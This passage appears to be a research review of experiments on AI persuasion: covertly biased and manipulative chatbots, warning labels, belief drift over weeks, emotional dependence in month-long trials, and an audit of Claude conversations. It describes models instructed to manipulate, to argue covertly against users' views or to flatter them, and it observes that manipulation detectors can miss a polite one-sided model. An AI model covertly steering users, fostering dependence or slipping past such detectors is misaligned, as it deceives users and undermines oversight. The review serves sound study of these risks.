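The AI was most effective in finance, where both versions changed more minds than the cards did and led more people to stake their money. On public policy, both versions shifted beliefs and made people more willing to sign a petition, but had no clear effect on donations. On health, only the manipulative version was better than the cards at reversing people's preferences, and the other version was worse than the cards at strengthening existing preferences. The cards may explain part of this difference between topics, because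 the health cards, which looked like reviews from a focus group, were more persuasive than the others.

Results also varied by country. Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the British and American groups differed in 5 of 14. Indian participants were more willing to act on health and policy, although their existing beliefs strengthened less. These comparisons pool the experimental conditions, so they don't show whether Indians respond differently to AI or to one-sided material in general. They are still a good reason not to assume that a model tested in Britain will have the same effect in India.

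To count the tactics, the researchers had another language model look for eight kinds of manipulative cue in the policy conversations. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the version instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the other. Yet the two versions didn't differ significantly in how many people changed their beliefs about policy.

People changed their minds more often in conversations where the AI maligned an outside group or cast doubt on the user's surroundings, and less often where it appealed to fear or guilt. Guilt may still work, since the model may have tried it mainly on people who were already resisting. No cue predicted what people did. The comparison between the two versions is stronger evidence, because the researchers assigned people to them at random. It suggests that an automated detector of manipulative phrases could flag a clumsy model and miss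 one that changes just as many minds with a polite, one-sided case.

### Labels and warnings

Telling people that they are talking to an AI may not reduce its influence on them. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required chatbots to give users this information. In the week before the rule took effect, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested such a label on 1,500 British adults, each of whom talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and by 13.1 points with one. The label probably made little difference because at least 98% of people in every group knew they were talking to an AI.

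A third group saw the same label together with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the instruction to hide its aim. Their support rose by only 6.3 points. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* reports a similar reduction in persuasion, of 48%, in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. A general warning that AIs can have instructions to persuade, and may present evidence selectively, produced this reduction. Telling people which side the AI would take gave no significant extra protection. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, a survey experiment with 2,144 Americans, ChatGPT was also less persuasive after people read that its training data leaned towards the party they opposed.

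Warnings have worked less well outside political argument. In the bookshop, the share of sponsored choices was 55.5% with the warning and labels, compared with 61.2% without them. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the data are consistent with a real reduction of up to about 12 points. In the autocomplete study, the researchers warned some people about the bias before they wrote and told others straight afterwards. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that "nothing helped".

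Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to take their side. For some of them, a banner stayed on screen saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. These people trusted the chatbot somewhat less and were less inclined to use it again. But they were about as sure as the others that they had been in the right, and no more willing to apologise or make amends. The experiment can't rule out a small benefit. The researchers had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 standard deviations would be worthwhile, and their results for how right people felt are compatible with a slightly larger effect.

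One experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* used a simpler task, in which people classified items with help from a biased AI and then alone. A general warning made them less likely to repeat the AI's bias when they worked alone, but it didn't stop them from following the AI's mistakes while they had its help.

Warnings halve the effect of a political chatbot but do little to reduce the effect of autocomplete. One plausible explanation is that a warning prompts people to argue back. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that people who saw the chatbot's instructions argued back more. Most adults have some political arguments ready, but a reader choosing between two unfamiliar novels has none to use. Someone writing an essay would have to argue with their own draft, and few people argue with a friend who takes their side in a quarrel. This is a guess,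 because the experiments also differed in their models, their wording and what they asked people to do.

Even the successful warnings would be hard to use against slow influence. A developer can't disclose a slant it doesn't know about. It could show everyone a general warning, but people who use an assistant every day would probably stop reading it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect that the effect of their disclosure might also weaken with repetition. A warning that kept working might lead people to reject good advice too.

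### From one session to a year

In the bookshop, history, autocomplete and DeepMind experiments, researchers took the final measurements soon after people had used the AI or read its output. The experiments give good evidence that people can miss an influence while it is happening, but they don't show whether it lasts. Most of them also used a model instructed to push people in one direction and paid people to finish the task, so they are better evidence of what AI can do to people than of what ordinary assistants are doing now.

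Karell, in AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, describes the effects of the history summaries as modest but says they could compound for someone who often asks chatbots for facts. Suppose someone read a slanted summary every week, each one moved them by 0.14 standard deviations, and half of the accumulated shift faded each month. Under the add-and-fade formula, the total would approach 0.9 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the middle of the population to about the 82nd percentile. An effect that large is hard to believe of history summaries, so either the shift fades much faster than this or later summaries have much less effect than the first.

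Short experiments can also make the danger look too small. A weekly effect of 0.03 standard deviations would add up to about 1.5 in a year if it never faded, but a simple trial would need about 17,000 people per group to detect one week's effect reliably. Salvi and colleagues point out that repeated use could increase the total effect by building trust in a shopping assistant, or reduce it by making customers suspicious. Researchers can find out which happens only by giving people the same assistant repeatedly and measuring the effect each time.

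## Trials lasting weeks: do political beliefs drift?

Researchers can easily test whether an AI's influence lasts by letting people talk to it once and surveying them again weeks later. Two studies that did this, published in Science and Nature in December 2025, provide the retention figures needed for the add-and-fade formula. In a third study, from November 2026, researchers gave people a covertly biased chatbot for eight weeks.

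### What is left after a month

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the British experiments with 19 language models discussed earlier. People rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model for about nine minutes, and rated it again. Those who talked to GPT-4o ended up about nine points closer to its position than a control group that had no conversation. A month later, the researchers resurveyed people who had talked to GPT-4o and found that 36% of the effect remained in a test on ten issues and 42% in a test on a much wider range.

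Both figures are lower than the half that David Rand, a senior author of both papers, gave the AFP news agency in the article Vanguard carried. Using the published figures changes the formula's result a little, so that weekly pushes level off at roughly five times the size of one push instead of 6.7 times.

The other study, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), looked at real elections. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Americans chatted for about six minutes with a bot that supported either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Trump supporters who got the pro-Harris bot moved almost four points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and Harris supporters who got the pro-Trump bot moved a little over two points towards Trump. About a third of the American effect remained after a month.

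The effects were larger in Canada and Poland. Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were that day. Talking to a bot that favoured a candidate rather than the rival raised the share who chose that candidate by two to three points in the United States, eight to ten in Canada and six to nine in Poland. Americans had probably already heard most of the arguments about Trump and Harris. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, Argyle says the bot changes how warmly people feel about the opposing candidate but not what they think of their own.

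One follow-up isn't enough to distinguish steady fading from a quick drop that leaves a permanent remainder. A quick drop is plausible because, after nine minutes with a polite and well-informed chatbot, some participants may have reported a bigger change than they felt. If the whole effect fades steadily, only a ninth would be left after two months. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that a chatbot's influence on moral judgements lasted at least two weeks, which is consistent with either possibility.

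Repeated conversations come closer to everyday use. *Talk2AI* (2026) had 770 Italian adults discuss a fixed topic, such as climate change or health misinformation, with an AI in each of four weeks. It assigned each person to one of four models, so researchers can track how views moved from week to week and whether the models differed. But because everyone used a chatbot, researchers can't tell how those people's views would have moved without one.

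In all of these studies, the researchers chose the topic and the participants agreed to discuss it, whereas someone who asks an assistant to fix a spreadsheet has not agreed to a political debate. In the election experiments, people also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects might not carry over to real politics.

### Eight weeks with a covertly biased chatbot

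Kalla ran the most direct test of slow political influence so far, randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a custom-built chatbot that secretly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third did too, and then had one conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

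Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the covert chatbot changed the result by one percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

The open conversation makes the small result much more informative. It moved answers by 21 points, so the small result can't be explained by people's views on this policy being too firm to move, or by the survey being too crude to pick up a change. Kalla also registered the study's plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick a convenient analysis afterwards.

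Earlier in the year, Kalla also co-wrote *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), which found that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements in survey experiments with 19,145 people. The eight-week trial suggests that this persuasiveness has little effect when the conversation is about something other than politics.

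The estimate of 0.034 is fairly uncertain. If the three groups were about equal in size, each had around 1,050 people, and a simple comparison of two groups would have a margin of error of about 0.085 standard deviations. Adjusting for people's original views might reduce that to about 0.06. The true effect could therefore be zero or about 0.1, three times the estimate. But even 0.1 is much smaller than the effect of the open conversation.

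Users would have had almost no chance of noticing an effect of 0.034, which is about two-thirds of a point on the newsreader's scale over two months.

### Secrecy or lack of opportunity?

Two obvious explanations for the tenfold gap are that the covert chatbot had to hide what it was doing and that it had to wait for the topic to come up.

Whether people know that a chatbot is trying to persuade them probably matters little, since telling them made no detectable difference in *Just the Facts*, the experiment on conspiracy beliefs. Having the chatbot hide the attempt may matter more, because this limits what it can write. In the bookshop experiment, instructions to conceal the persuasion roughly halved its effect. If the same were true of economic policy, the effect would fall from 0.36 to about 0.18, leaving another fivefold drop to explain.

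Brevity alone doesn't seem to make an AI less persuasive. In one test, *Just the Facts* instructed the AI to be as brief as it could while still being persuasive. Its side of the conversation shrank from about 1,200 words to 600, and it persuaded people about as well. But even the brief version made almost 18 factual claims on average, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. A chatbot that slips a remark about tariffs into an answer about the price of a washing machine can't make many claims without being noticed.

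Lack of opportunity is therefore the more likely explanation for most of the gap. An average shift of 0.034 could mean that everyone moved a tiny amount, or that about one person in ten had a conversation as persuasive as the open one while the other nine never raised the subject. In the second case, the average is a fair estimate of the effect on the public but understates the risk for someone who discusses economics with an assistant every evening.

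### From eight weeks to a year

The eight-week result could lead to very different totals after a year, depending on how influence fades. The table starts from 0.034 standard deviations at eight weeks and assumes that the chatbot pushes equally hard every week.

| How the influence fades | Shift after a year (SD) | Does it level off? |
|---|---|---|
| Steadily, with a third left after a month | 0.039 | Yes, at 0.039 |
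| Steadily, with 42% left after a month | 0.042 | Yes, at 0.042 |
| Two-thirds of each push gone within a week, the rest permanent | 0.18 | No |
| Not at all | 0.22 | No |

If influence fades steadily and a third of it remains after each month, the participants had already reached about 87% of the maximum effect this chatbot could have on them, so another ten months would add almost nothing. A shift of 0.039 would move a person from the 50th percentile of the population to between the 51st and 52nd, and a shift of 0.22 would move them to about the 59th.

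A third of a single conversation's effect can remain after a month whether the effect fades steadily or is partly permanent. But if it is partly permanent, the predicted shift after a year is almost five times as large. The retention studies therefore support the reassuring forecast only if the remaining third keeps fading. Every figure in the table would also be about three times as large if the true effect at eight weeks were 0.1.

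An extra survey halfway through the trial wouldn't have helped much. At four weeks, the shift would be 0.025 with steady fading and 0.017 with no fading, and groups of about a thousand people are far too small to detect that difference. The people who had the open conversation offer a better test because their views moved so much. Three months later, their shift of 0.36 would have shrunk to about 0.01 if it faded steadily, but would still be 0.12 if a third of it was permanent. A follow-up survey of that group could probably show which had happened.

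Even a permanent effect would probably add up to less than the table suggests, because a chatbot with only one policy to argue about would soon run out of new arguments. Unless the original estimate was too low, a shift of 0.2 over a year looks like the high end of what this chatbot could do.

### How reassuring is the result?

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbots can't force users into openly persuasive conversations. Results from real campaigns give this view some support. Tadepalli notes that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements for the 2026 US midterm elections, and the Republicans, who accounted for about 90% of the spending, did badly. In one campaign that used chatbots to send text messages, only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied.

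Tadepalli also argues that effective AI campaigning should have produced a late swing to the Republicans, which the polls would have partly missed. Instead, the polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. This is reasonable evidence against an effective last-minute AI campaign, though polls can be wrong for many reasons. It is hardly evidence against slow drift, because the polls would already have captured opinions that changed over the previous year.

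The trial was limited to a single economic policy, on which one conversation could change many answers. People would probably move less on abortion, where most have firmer views. But a real assistant's slant is unlikely to be confined to one policy. An assistant slightly biased towards free markets could show that bias in answers about rents, wages, bus fares and hospital queues, so it would have many more opportunities to influence people than Kalla's chatbot did.

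The chatbot also argued only against what each person already believed. AI may be most persuasive in this direction, since *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that AI could make people less sure of their politics but not more sure. The trial didn't test a sycophantic assistant, which agrees with its users and could do so in any conversation, not just those about one policy. It also didn't test an assistant that people have trusted for years, which they might listen to more sympathetically than a chatbot they have used for two months.

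Models are also becoming more persuasive. Tadepalli describes *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), which found that AIs moved people's views on policy about five points more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did, across nearly 20,000 conversations. But if the main limit on drift is that politics rarely comes up, a model twice as persuasive would still move people by only about 0.07 standard deviations in eight weeks, instead of 0.034. A model that steered conversations towards politics could have a much larger effect, although users would be more likely to notice.

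The result is good evidence that an assistant with a hidden view on one policy won't change many minds in two months of ordinary use, but weaker evidence about a broad slant or years of use. It also can't rule out large changes in a few people, since these would barely move the average across the roughly 1,050 people who had the covert chatbot.

### One point across a billion users

A shift that is negligible for each person may still matter if enough people share it. If a billion people used the same assistant and it moved them all by one percentage point in the same direction, ten million more people would take one side of the question. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary by Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai on the Nature and Science studies, estimates that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point and notes that such shifts can matter a great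 deal in close races. If one voter in a hundred switches from a party to its main rival, the gap between them changes by two points.

The company behind a popular assistant would also have an advantage over any campaign. Simon cites an estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with AI and $100 by traditional methods, including the cost of reaching people. The company wouldn't have to pay to reach people who already use its assistant every day. If the assistant's slant came from its training data, it would also reach them without a campaign manager deciding to spread it.

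But the chatbot in Kalla's study argued against each person's existing view, so supporters and opponents of the policy received opposite arguments, and the one-point shift was not in a shared direction. An assistant with a consistent slant would tell many of its users what they already thought. If users are evenly divided on a policy, and the assistant moves opponents by one point but leaves supporters where they are, the overall shift is half a point, or five million people in a billion. It would be smaller if competing assistants leaned in different directions.

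An opinion about a policy is also easier to change than a vote. In the American election experiment, an openly partisan chatbot changed voting intentions by two or three points, roughly a tenth of the 21 points by which open persuasion moved answers on the economic policy. If covert influence weakened in the same proportion, a one-point shift on a policy would become a shift of about a tenth of a point in a presidential vote. This is a very rough guess because it compares different experiments and models, but it suggests that a covert slant on one policy would decide only an extremely close election.

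*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that AI conversations also had sizable effects on political behaviour. The experiments used direct persuasion, so they don't show whether a small, covert shift in opinion would lead anyone to sign a petition or join a march.

The scale argument is strongest where many people use one assistant, its slant covers many subjects, and no rival slants the other way. Under those conditions, a shift of half a point on each of fifty policies could noticeably change a country's politics, even though no user could point to a conversation that changed their mind. If the effects fade steadily, most of that change would disappear within a few months of the company correcting the slant, but if part of each effect is permanent, some of the change would remain.

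The participants in Kalla's trial were probably protected from drift mainly because they seldom talked to a chatbot about one economic policy. Rarely discussing a particular topic doesn't limit dependence in the same way, because a conversation about anything can strengthen the habit of turning to the assistant.

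## Trials lasting weeks: does dependence grow?

Two large trials have tested whether people grow attached to an AI or come to prefer it to other people. In both, researchers had volunteers talk to an AI almost every day for four weeks. One trial varied how much the AI behaved like a friend, and the other varied what people talked about.

### A dial for friendliness

The UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford ran the larger trial, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). To make a model friendlier by exact amounts, the researchers built a steering vector for Llama 3.1, which anyone can download and alter.

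Each layer of a language model turns the conversation into long lists of numbers, which determine what words are likely to come next. A steering vector, v, is another list that researchers add to the model's own list, h, at one layer. The model then continues from h + λv, where λ is a number the researchers choose. To find v, Kirk and colleagues used about 16,000 examples, each with a message and two possible replies, one that sought a relationship and one that avoided it. They trained v so that adding it made the first kind of reply more likely and subtracting it did the same for the second.

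The trial used five settings of λ, from −1 to +1. At 0 the model behaves normally. At +1 it jokes, expresses feelings, claims experiences a program can't have had and shows a personal interest in the user, while at −1 it is cold and formal. Written instructions would have been simpler, but users can get a model to drop them by asking it to act more like a tool. When tested with such requests, models that relied on instructions changed by about four points on a ten-point friendliness scale, while the steered model changed by less than a quarter of a point.

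Warmer settings also made the model more sycophantic, so the trial can't show whether warmth or sycophancy made people attached to it.

In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to their model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Random assignment determined their setting, whether they discussed their personal lives or British politics, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had a single session and answered follow-up questions roughly a month later.

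### Liking falls while wanting rises

Addiction researchers distinguish between liking something and wanting it. The two usually go together, but a smoker can enjoy cigarettes less each year and still crave them as much as ever. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking people after each conversation how likeable and engaging the model was. Their main measure of wanting was separation distress, which people reported each Friday by rating how sad they were that the week's conversations were over.

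After the first session, people rated the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the warm models fell by about 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the cold ones rose by about 0.19. If those trends had continued, the gap would have closed roughly two weeks after the trial ended. People never found the warm models more helpful.

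Separation distress averaged 6 points higher over the month with warm models than with cold ones. It rose by about 2 points a week across all settings, and somewhat faster with warmer models. But most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose both the AI and some easy work at £12 an hour. Everyone received the same pay, so losing it can't explain the 6-point difference, but it might explain part of the rise over time. The trial is therefore good evidence that warmer models make people more attached, but weaker evidence that the attachment deepens steadily.

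At the end of the trial, the researchers told people that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the AI or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took time and earned nothing extra, yet 44% did it. In a separate single-session trial, the odds were about half as high, which implies a share of around 28%. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two trials, so this comparison is only suggestive. The goodbye rate also didn't differ significantly between warm and cold models overall, partly because unexpectedly many people said goodbye to the coldest model.

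After the month, people who used warm models also rated themselves about 6 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future. A single session with a warm model had no detectable effect on this rating a month later.

Kirk and colleagues then looked at each person's trend and found that 23% came to want the AI more while liking it less, which they treat as a sign of dependency forming. By their estimate, giving 23 people a warm model instead of a cold one produces one extra case. If the warm model's users also discuss their feelings and the cold model's users discuss politics, there is one extra case for every 11 people. The main classification uses only the direction of each trend, not its size, so these figures are less alarming than they sound. Someone whose enjoyment slipped slightly and who felt a little sadder in the farewell week could count as a case.

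Some attachment might be acceptable if the AI did people good, but by the end of the month the warm models had made no detectable difference to depression, anxiety, loneliness or general wellbeing. This null result is fairly precise. For emotional health, the data are consistent with an effect of at most about 0.05 standard deviations in either direction. Conversations with warm models did improve people's mood slightly more than conversations with cold ones, but this advantage shrank over the month.

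People who discussed their personal lives ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. But compared with people who had only one session, they were no worse off, while the politics group was somewhat better off, so the personal conversations may not have hurt them. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations may have replaced something more beneficial. It would be surprising if discussing government policy with a chatbot improved people's emotional health. This comparison wasn't randomised either, so the two trials may have attracted slightly different volunteers.

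Users could easily tell whether the model remembered them, but memory had no detectable effect on how much they liked it and little effect on most other results. Even without a memory, the warm models seemed more personalised to users than the cold ones.

The trial also found a small drift in belief. After a month with a warm model, people were about 5 points more inclined to believe that AI systems are really conscious. The single session produced no clear change, so Kirk and colleagues conclude that repeated contact is necessary. But the daily users answered at the end of their last session, whereas the others answered a month after their only one. A single session might have had an effect that faded by then. The same problem affects the comparison of people's plans to seek AI companionship.

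### Why a test at launch would mislead

Suppose a developer has a warm and a cold version of an assistant, and asks each person to try one version once and rate it. The warm version scores 11 points higher, so the developer releases it. A month later, most of that difference has gone. Developers also train models on ratings of brief exchanges, and Kirk and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why current models are already so sociable and sycophantic.

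The one-session test would also miss the attachment. With daily use, a warmer model made people more likely to say goodbye, and to plan on AI companionship a month later. The single-session trial detected neither effect.

A longer test wouldn't help if the developer measured the wrong thing. Return visits, for example, measure how much people want to use the system rather than how much they like it. The developer would have to ask people about their enjoyment and wellbeing after several weeks, and compare their answers with those of people who had a less friendly version.

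Tests that examine only the model have a different weakness. They can show that a model is friendly, but not whether anyone has become attached to it. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk about the AI Security Institute's research, Gausen says the most common tests of influence score a model's replies, although the effect of those replies depends on the user, the setting and how long the user has been talking to the model.

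A benchmark could even flag the wrong model, because attachment was greatest at the moderate setting of λ = 0.5 and lower at +1, where the model seems to have been so effusive that it put people off. A developer who removed only the most effusive version might keep the one that people find hardest to give up. When Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, relationship-seeking was increasing, and the typical 2025 model matched a setting of about 0.3. The closest of the trial's five settings is 0.5, which produced the most attachment.

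### Twenty-eight days with ChatGPT

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran the other trial, in which 981 people used ChatGPT with GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned people to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked, and to use text, a neutral ChatGPT voice or an expressive one. Two papers draw on this trial, and their findings at first seem to conflict.

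In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the AI and problematic use. They found no significant effect of topic or voice on any of these. But people who chose to use the chatbot more did consistently worse, whichever group they were in.

Heavy use may not have caused this, because people weren't randomly assigned to be heavy users. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* describes repeated surveys in which people who felt more isolated tended to use chatbots for company more often four months later. The surveys also suggested an effect in the other direction, so heavy use may be both a result and a cause of loneliness.

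*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used the same trial to study whom people prefer to talk to about personal issues. Over the 28 days, the share choosing AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. People could choose both, so the shares add up to more than 100%. Almost all the change came from two of the three groups.

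| Topic of the daily conversations | Chose AI, before and after | Chose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Relative to the non-personal group, personal conversations raised the share choosing AI by about 13 points and lowered the share choosing a human by about 9. Using ChatGPT every day was evidently not enough to make people want to confide in it, but they didn't need to confide in it often for their preferences to shift. In the group that could discuss anything, only about one conversation in ten was mainly emotional support, compared with four in ten in the personal group, yet preference for AI rose almost as much. Preference for humans also fell in that group, though not significantly more than in the non-personal group.

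*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) cites these results as the most direct evidence that support from an AI is path-dependent, meaning that using it once makes people more likely to use it again. The essay argues that this process can start without heavy use of a companion app, for example when someone opens ChatGPT to fix a CV and ends up complaining about their manager.

The trial has a weakness that could inflate the shift. The analysis includes only 981 of the 2,539 people enrolled, mostly because the others missed daily tasks or surveys, or used the chatbot too little. In the British trial, about nine in ten people stayed to the end. The three groups also differed at the start. Before the trial, 31.6% of the personal group chose AI, compared with 20.2% of the non-personal group, a gap that chance would rarely produce in groups of this size. Perhaps people who disliked confiding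 in a chatbot were more likely to drop out of the personal group, leaving those most likely to warm to it. Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's initial preferences, but they couldn't adjust for how the people who left would have changed.

Another difficulty is that the survey question allowed "no preference" as an answer. A person who switched from "human" to "no preference" would count as having moved away from humans, although they might be just as happy to talk to a friend as before. Personal issues were also only one of the seven situations surveyed. They are the most relevant to dependence, but the results don't show a general turn away from people.

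The two papers can both be right. In the trial, what people talked about changed whom they said they would confide in, without detectably changing how lonely they were or how much they saw other people. Preferences may change before behaviour does, in which case four weeks was too short to see the consequences. The new preference may also have few consequences, because most people who added AI to their list of confidants kept humans on it.

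### Harm or reasonable learning?

A woman who used to ring her sister after a bad day might have good reasons for typing to the assistant instead. She can use it at two in the morning, talk for as long as she likes, and keep the conversation from her family. If she had never tried it before, her change in preference may just mean she has learned something true about it.

Shi and colleagues also ran two short experiments that support this view. People recalled an emotional experience, said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or another participant, and were then randomly assigned to one or the other for a five-minute chat. Those who got the AI found it more supportive and less judgmental than they had expected, even if they had wanted a human. Afterwards, 70.1% of them chose an AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person.

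Shi and colleagues present this as evidence that talking to an AI makes people want to do it again, but their published counts suggest that most of the gap came from the people who talked to a human. In the AI group, the share who preferred an AI barely changed from about 68% before the conversation. In the human group, it fell from about 62% to 45.5%. These comparisons are rough because the wording of the question changed slightly, from "another participant" before the conversation to "a human stranger" after it. The share in the human group probably fell because strangers turned out to be much less judgmental than people had feared.

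This suggests that reasonable learning could still go wrong, because people learn only about the listeners they try. If the woman takes every bad day to the assistant, she keeps finding out how good it is and never finds out that a colleague would have been kind too. Each decision makes sense given what she knows, but her experience becomes more and more one-sided. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* argues that the imbalance is greater with AI than with human friends, because the AI is always available and some companion apps use manipulative tactics to stop people leaving. The sister loses something as well, and neither trial measured the effect on people who get fewer calls.

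The British trial fits the learning explanation less well. As the weeks passed, people enjoyed the friendly AI less and felt less understood by it, and their separation distress rose while their wellbeing did not measurably improve. If they had been discovering that it was good for them, they should have gone on enjoying it, and perhaps felt better after a month. But a friendship can be worth having without improving someone's score on a depression scale, just as many people would be sorry to lose a radio programme that has never improved their mental health.

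The change in preference would be harmful if it led people to neglect relationships they would otherwise have valued. The 28-day trial showed no sign of this, since the conversation topic did not significantly affect how much people socialised. But five minutes a day takes little time from other relationships. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they measured stated preferences, not whom people turned to in daily life. They suggest that assistants could encourage users who bring them emotional problems to talk to other people too. This seems worth testing, given how people responded to five minutes with a stranger.

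### What users mean by dependence

Researchers may also be measuring the wrong kind of dependence. Many of the questionnaires come from addiction research and ask about craving or distress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly describes emotional dependence in terms of intense need, unhealthy submission and self-deception. Gradual dependence need not be nearly this severe.

Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, asked 290 Americans aged 18 to 25, all of whom used chatbots at least weekly, what dependence meant to them. Of these, 74 said they felt dependent on AI. Yet on average even this group disagreed with the statements in existing dependence scales. When asked whether they were emotionally dependent on chatbots, or couldn't bear to lose access to them, they typically gave the lowest answer on the scale.

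Only five of the 74 used AI for companionship. Most described asking the chatbot first about everything, using it to save effort, and handing over learning and decisions to it. A programmer who had switched from writing code to checking the AI's noticed their skills fading. A student had relied completely on AI to pass a maths class. Others couldn't make a decision without consulting it, or had begun to doubt that they had any skills of their own.

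The student who can't do the maths has a real problem, whether or not "dependence" is the right name for it, and asking about craving won't reveal it. People do use the word "dependent" loosely. Someone may say they depend on their car without having a disorder, and Milton and colleagues cite researchers who warn against treating ordinary chatbot use as an addiction.

People who called themselves dependent scored higher than the others on several questions, so the existing scales put people in roughly the right order. But nearly everyone scores near the bottom. A researcher who counts only people above a clinical cut-off will find very few, and one who compares averages may miss small changes because so many answers are already at the minimum. This could be one reason why Fang and colleagues found no significant effect on dependence, while answers to the simpler question about whom people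 would talk to shifted.

The British trial's questions have the opposite problem, because they can count harmless behaviour as attachment. The trial's measure of reliance combined wanting to talk to the AI between sessions with having used the AI's information or advice that week. A person who followed a sensible suggestion about sleep would score higher on reliance, though many people would call that a successful conversation.

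Time spent is also a poor guide to dependence. The young adults who felt dependent used chatbots several times a day and the rest used them several times a week, but session length didn't clearly distinguish the two groups. Some American states require companion chatbots to show a warning after three hours of use. That rule would miss someone who asks forty quick questions over a day.

Neither four-week trial reproduced that pattern, because the assigned task in both was one short conversation a day. The trials also didn't test whether people became worse at doing things alone. Researchers could test this by giving some people an assistant for several months, taking it away for a day, and comparing how they and a control group write a letter or plan a budget without help. The result wouldn't depend on how anyone understands the word "dependence".

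### No group without AI

In both trials, every group in the four-week comparison talked to an AI, so the results are much better evidence about the effects of a warmer model or a more personal topic than about the effect of using AI at all. If 28 days of ChatGPT use had made everyone slightly lonelier regardless of topic, Fang and colleagues would still have found no difference between the groups. A benefit shared by everyone would have been just as hard to detect.

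The single-session group in the British research is the closest to a group without AI, but its members weren't randomly assigned and could still use their own chatbots at home. A third of the people in the daily-use trial had already used AI for company or emotional support in the previous year.

Both trials also took their last measurements when the four weeks ended, so nobody knows how long the extra 6 points of separation distress lasted, or whether people who had come to prefer confiding in ChatGPT kept that preference after they stopped using it every day. Researchers would need at least one later survey to estimate how much of the dependence persists, as they have done for political persuasion.

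Researchers could create a group without AI by randomly assigning regular users to stop or continue using it, the same test that belief drift needs, but the trial would be hard to run. Some users become distressed when they lose a model they are attached to, so researchers would have to let people drop out. The most dependent users would probably leave first or refuse to take part, and the trial would then underestimate dependence.

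## Conversation records and model audits

The trials of dependence followed about 3,000 volunteers for four weeks. The companies that run AI assistants have records of what hundreds of millions of people typed over several years, without assigned topics or payment. If wide deployment reveals slow influence, signs of it should appear in these records.

### A million and a half conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed a random sample of 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. They looked for disempowerment potential, meaning signs that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions.

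The study illustrates the three kinds of distortion with someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant could distort a belief by convincing this person that the forest is only scrubland. It could distort a value judgement by pressing them to rank jobs above wildlife when they care more about wildlife. Or it could distort an action by drafting a letter to the planners that misstates their view, which they might send because they are short of time. The study measures the potential for distortion because a transcript rarely shows what someone's real values are. Doctors have similar potential to distort their patients' beliefs and choices, since they control prescriptions and much of what patients know about their illness, but that doesn't mean they do so.

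To protect privacy, no researcher read the conversations. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, filtered out irrelevant ones, such as routine coding, which left 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each kind of distortion in each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. Under its instructions, failing to correct a mistaken statistic is mild, while telling someone they are right about a government plot is severe. It also rated how far the user treated the AI as an authority, was attached to it, relied on it, or was in a vulnerable state. It then wrote summaries, which software grouped by similarity so the researchers could see common patterns.

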